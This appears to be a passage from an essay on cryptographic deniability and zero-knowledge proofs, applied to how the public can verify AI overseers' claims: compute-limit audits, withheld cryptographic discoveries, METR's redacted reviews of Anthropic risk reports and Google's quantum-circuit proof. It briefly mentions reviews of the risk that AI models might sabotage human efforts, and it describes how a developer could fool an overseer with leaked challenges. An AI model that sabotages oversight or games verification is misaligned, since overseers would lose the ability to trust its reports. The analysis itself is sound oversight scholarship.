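*Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,200 people played jurors in the trial of a governor accused of taking a bribe. The main evidence was a screenshot of a chat. When the defence simply said it was fake, about two-thirds of participants still found it convincing, although 70% of all participants had faked a screenshot before or thought they could.

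Other participants either heard cryptographers explain that nothing proved who had written the message or learned about a tool for editing chats. At most 26% of each group found the screenshot convincing. Participants who tried the tool themselves were more likely to believe the denial than those who heard from the cryptographers.

The experiment shows that people can learn to distrust a screenshot, but it leaves out much of what a real jury would consider. A bare denial may also seem suspicious in a courtroom, which would make the other defences look more effective by comparison. Reitinger and colleagues first tried a story about a politician whose messages leaked to the press. The four people who tested it struggled to decide whether to believe the denial, largely because they wanted to know more about the politician and the circumstances.

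*Cryptographic Deniability* also describes a survey in which 664 Americans imagined someone telling them that another person had spoken badly of them, and rated their trust in the claim from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings.

| Person making the claim | Says it aloud | Shows a screenshot | Shows the chat in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy person | 7.94 | 9.06 | 9.33 |
| Acquaintance | 5.93 | 7.80 | 8.31 |
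| Untrustworthy person | 3.60 | 5.93 | 6.65 |

Showing the chat made the biggest difference for the people participants trusted least. When an untrustworthy person accused a trustworthy one, the average rating rose from 2.89 for a spoken claim to 6.19 for a chat in the app. If forging a chat were as easy as lying, the ratings in each row should be about the same.

Trusting a chat more than a spoken claim is partly reasonable, because most people can't easily forge a message inside the app. But participants also trusted screenshots much more than speech, even though they considered screenshots far easier to fake. The perceived difficulty of forgery correlated only weakly with how much more they trusted a chat than a spoken claim.

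A swindler could take advantage of this. In another question, someone claimed the participant owed $50 for a dinner the participant didn't remember. When an untrustworthy person made the claim, the average rating was 4.48 if they only said it, but 7.67 if they showed a chat in which the participant seemed to admit the debt.

Collins and colleagues suggest that Signal should let users edit both sent and received messages on their own phones. This would make forging a chat almost as easy as lying. In *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built such a feature into a version of Signal. It lets users change a message's text, sender and time without affecting the other person's copy. They tested it with 35 students at an American university, using a story about two roommates disagreeing over rent. The students found the feature easy to use and generally understood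 what it meant for deniability, but disagreed about when deniability was desirable. Most said it would not make them switch to another app. The sample was small and young, so other users might respond differently.

In the survey of 664 Americans, 60.2% wanted only the ability to prove who sent a message, which is the opposite of deniability, and 12.7% wanted only deniability. Almost all participants (98%) could think of a time when they had needed such proof, compared with 61% for deniability. Only 0.6% understood the definition of deniability on the website of OTR, the protocol that brought it to online chat. The researchers warn that earlier questions about verifying senders may have influenced the participants' preferences.

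Experts also disagree. In *Value of deniability*, a 2014 mailing-list discussion, one participant argued that permanent proof of who wrote a message departs further from what people expect than deniability does. People who speak face to face don't normally leave such proof behind.

### Leakers and thieves

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) lists the assumption that the third party has no trust in the recipient as a limitation of deniable messages. This assumption is often wrong when the recipient is a witness in court, but it can be reasonable when the recipient is an anonymous leaker or a thief. The case for cryptographic deniability is strongest when the recipient is one of the latter two.

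In the first table, a source with no chance of being honest leaves the judge's belief at 0.50. If the messages carried digital signatures, the same source could raise it almost to certainty. A source who is honest with probability 0.99 could raise it to 0.99 without signatures, so signatures would add very little. Signatures therefore help most when nobody has reason to believe the source, and deniability removes that benefit.

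The DKIM signatures on the emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign show that a signature can help a thief prove stolen messages are authentic. The campaign suggested that someone had doctored the emails, but readers could rely on the signatures instead of trusting the thief or WikiLeaks. Collins and colleagues note that the judge in this case was the general public.

Without signatures, the campaign's denial would have been more plausible, but people might still have believed the emails. The survey suggests that many people trust a chat even when an untrustworthy person shows it to them. A large leak also gives journalists many details to check against known events, and some recipients may confirm what they received.

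Deniability puts honest people at a disadvantage when nobody believes them. Collins and colleagues point out that it could prevent someone who receives abusive messages from proving who wrote them, although courts usually have other evidence too. Victims whom the police or the court distrust would have gained the most from a signature, since a trusted victim's testimony already carries weight and she loses little without one. Deniability removes that proof for the distrusted victim as well as for the thief.

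## When an AI overseer is convinced and others are not

Suppose the law limits how much computing power an AI developer may use to train a model. A developer keeps its training records secret but convinces a government agency, through a private zero-knowledge proof, that it stayed within the limit. The agency then announces that the developer complied. The agency is in Bob's position, and the public is in the judge's. The transcript gives the public no reason to believe the announcement, because the agency could have written the transcript without the developer.

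The public can't rule out that the developer fooled the agency. A sound protocol makes this very unlikely, but only if the agency's software works correctly and the developer proved exactly what the agency announced. The public also can't rule out that the agency is lying, or that an inspector gave the developer the challenges in advance, which would leave the same transcript as an honest run. The inspector who drew the challenges knows whether she kept them secret, but even her director has only her word and a transcript that she could have forged.

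The record also doesn't help a developer that the agency wrongly accuses of failing. The developer can publish its own transcript showing all correct answers, but a developer that broke the limit could produce the same thing with a simulator. The accused developer can also offer to repeat the proof for someone else. This works if the claim concerns something that still exists, such as a model whose weights the developer has committed to, but it can't settle a dispute about what happened during the first run, such as whether the developer refused to answer.

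In practice, AI overseers rarely have even this much. The British cybersecurity agency and the outside evaluators discussed below received briefings, read documents or interviewed staff, and then reported their conclusions. Their reports are testimony, not zero-knowledge proofs, and no theorem limits how often they are wrong.

### A discovery with secret details

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the new post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to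 disclose.

Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had vouched for the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

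Martin doesn't report how the NCSC checked the discovery. Its confirmation is a second opinion if its mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, but adds little if they relied on the NSA's assessment, just as Carol's testimony added nothing when she had only seen Bob's transcript. The two companies don't clearly confirm each other either, because they didn't say whether they had found the same weakness.

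The companies' actions are also evidence. Both had planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Switching early is expensive, which suggests they believe what they announced, but others can't learn from it which algorithm is weak or how fast the attack is.

Anthropic had published other cryptographic results in detail. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said this attack wasn't practical. These cryptographers could not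 assess the withheld weaknesses in the same way. Caputo and colleagues write that the week's mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

### Reviews of reports that the public can't read in full

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic material. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) and METR's 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 concern the risk that Claude models might sabotage human efforts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a related risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*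 (2026) concern AI's role in Anthropic's own research. The last column of the table is inferred from the terms of each review.

| Review | What METR saw | What it published | What readers had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other materials | A review of Anthropic's case that the risk was very low but not negligible | That the hidden passages supported the case |
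| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | A review that also describes the redactions | That METR described them fairly |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to over two dozen questions | A review that tries to flag conclusions based on non-public evidence | Anthropic's answers and METR's reading of them |
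| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | A review that Anthropic could have vetoed | The facts in Anthropic's report |
| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Its main conclusions, without most of the evidence it found most informative | METR's interpretation of that evidence |

A right of veto creates the jealous reporter's problem, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions during its check. They expected the terms to be different in future.

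METR had much more access for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

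Readers can examine part of the case for this number. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they don't for the cryptographic weaknesses.

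METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but in the private version considered a larger speed-up plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

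These findings are more credible than equally well-informed praise would have been, because an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to invent them. They therefore raise a reader's confidence even without the evidence behind them.

### Google's secret circuits

Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check when it withheld the details of a dangerous result. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum with fewer resources than earlier methods, but kept the quantum circuits (the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out) secret. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that unsubstantiated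 estimates can damage public confidence in a cryptocurrency and so amount to an attack on it.

The proof covers the step of the attack that takes the most computation, adding two points on an elliptic curve. It shows that a checking program checked the secret circuit and accepted it.

1. It computed a hash of the circuit, which Google published as a fingerprint.
2. It derived 9,024 test inputs by hashing the circuit.
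3. It simulated the circuit on every input and confirmed that the answers were right.
4. It counted the circuit's resources and confirmed that they stayed within the published limits.

A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^(−130). Because step 2 uses Fiat–Shamir, a cheat could keep changing the circuit slightly and retrying, but would need far too many attempts to succeed.

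One of the circuits, which performs a single addition, has published limits of 1,175 qubits (the quantum computer's units of memory) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. The full attack performs 28 of these additions. Each needs a further 3·2^16 = 196,608 gates to look up values in a table, so the total is 28·2,896,608, or about 81 million gates. The attack also needs 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both totals are within the announced limits of 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits. The zero-knowledge proof doesn't cover this part of the argument, so readers have to follow it in the paper. The estimate that a quantum computer could find a key in about nine minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

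About two weeks after Google published its proof, the security company Trail of Bits announced that it had forged a better one. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a forged proof that passed Google's original verification, for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates. The cryptography was sound, but bugs in the checking program made it miscount resources and accept operations that a quantum computer can't perform. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

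Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. But outsiders could find the bugs because Google had published the program. They have no similar way to look for mistakes in the NCSC's assessment or in METR's reading of redacted evidence.

The secret lasted about two months before André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out circuits with similar costs from the team's earlier papers, as Gidney (2026), one of Google's researchers, recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney now favours open publication, arguing that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. A public proof also shows criminals or governments whom to coerce for the secret. Others still publish a zero-knowledge proof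 and withhold the solution. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, WarpSpeed did this with a circuit, designed by its AI system, that is 2.5 times more efficient than Google's initial ones.

### The case for and against keeping the evidence private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives METR employee-like access but doesn't publish everything METR sees. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions, along with whatever evidence they can share.

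Confidentiality alone would serve this purpose unless somebody leaked the information, and non-transferability limits the damage from a leak. If one of the companies had given the NSA a designated-verifier proof that its attack worked, the NSA would have been convinced. A spy who stole the proof could not have used it to convince another government, because the NSA could have forged it. The proof would also have avoided Gidney's problem of publicly identifying who holds the secret. This is an inference from how such proofs work, and the companies mention no such proof in their statement.

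*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, which makes it easier for a company to choose friendly evaluators. Published evidence also lets competing developers learn from each other's safety work, which is legally and socially difficult to share in private.

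Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. Her team investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and published a description of its methods, but not the prompts it used.

A transferable zero-knowledge proof would only partly answer her objection. It would let everyone check that a precise claim is true, but would still hide the evidence scientists need to decide whether the claim is the right one to make. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A proof that the data was genuine would not have shown which interpretation was correct.

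### Remedies and what they cost

The agency in the opening example could take its challenges from a public randomness beacon after the developer had posted its commitment. The public would then know that no inspector had leaked the challenges in advance. If the developer's answers were public too, anyone could check the whole proof. The training records would stay secret, but the developer could no longer hide that it had attempted the proof or whether it had succeeded.

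This works fully only if a fixed rule decides whether an answer is correct. In an ordinary inspection, a beacon can only choose what the inspectors look at. Suppose a developer commits to a list of 1,000 training runs, 50 of which broke the limit, and the beacon picks 60 for inspection. The chance that all 60 are legal is about 4%. The public can check that the selection was random, but still has to trust the inspectors' account of what the 60 records contained. The developer may also have left illegal runs off the list.

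Several overseers can also choose the challenge jointly, as verifiers who distrust each other can in Schnorr's protocol. If even one overseer keeps its contribution secret until the developer has committed, the developer can't predict the challenge. Each member of the public therefore needs to trust only one overseer. This could suit a treaty between rival states, since each population could rely on its own inspectors. This proposal is an inference from the joint challenges described earlier and does not describe an existing arrangement.

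A zero-knowledge proof can be shown to more overseers without revealing the secret, whereas each additional reader in a document review could leak the contents. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. But if several evaluators rely on the same internal report, a false statement in it can mislead all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

A developer could also sign everything it gives the overseer. Signatures need no formal statement, so they work for interview notes, logs and reports as well as for proofs. If the signed messages include the challenges, the agency can't invent a failed run, and the developer can't disown a real one. A developer that passed would want the agency to sign the challenges, to show that the developer didn't make them up. But signatures don't reveal whether an inspector leaked the challenges, because the developer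 and the agency would sign the same messages either way. The developer's signatures would also help a thief prove that files stolen from the agency were genuine, as DKIM signatures helped authenticate the Clinton campaign's stolen emails.

A commitment gives up less secrecy. When Anthropic releases a redacted report, it could publish a hash of the full text combined with a long random number. The random number prevents people from testing guesses about the missing passages. If a court later ordered the company to release the full report, anyone could check whether the text had changed. Google's circuit fingerprints allow the same check. Until the release, though, readers can't use the hash to judge whether the hidden text is accurate.

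Publicly checkable proofs remove the need to trust the overseer's word, but they only work for claims that a computer program can check. FlashProve proves one such claim, that a particular set of committed weights produced a particular reply. The claim that a model poses little catastrophic risk isn't precise enough for a program to check. Cotra thinks that developers' current safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that producing more evidence is more urgent than verifying those claims.

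A weakness in cryptography is easier to state precisely. If one of the companies had a practical attack on discrete logarithms, for example, it could take a public key from a beacon and publish the matching secret key. In the toy group, if the beacon produced 13, publishing 7 would convince everyone without revealing the method. But this would reveal which kind of cryptography was weak, and the companies chose to keep that secret. If the attack were faster than expected but still too slow to run, the companies would have to prove a formal statement about its running time, and experts would have to check that the statement meant what they claimed.
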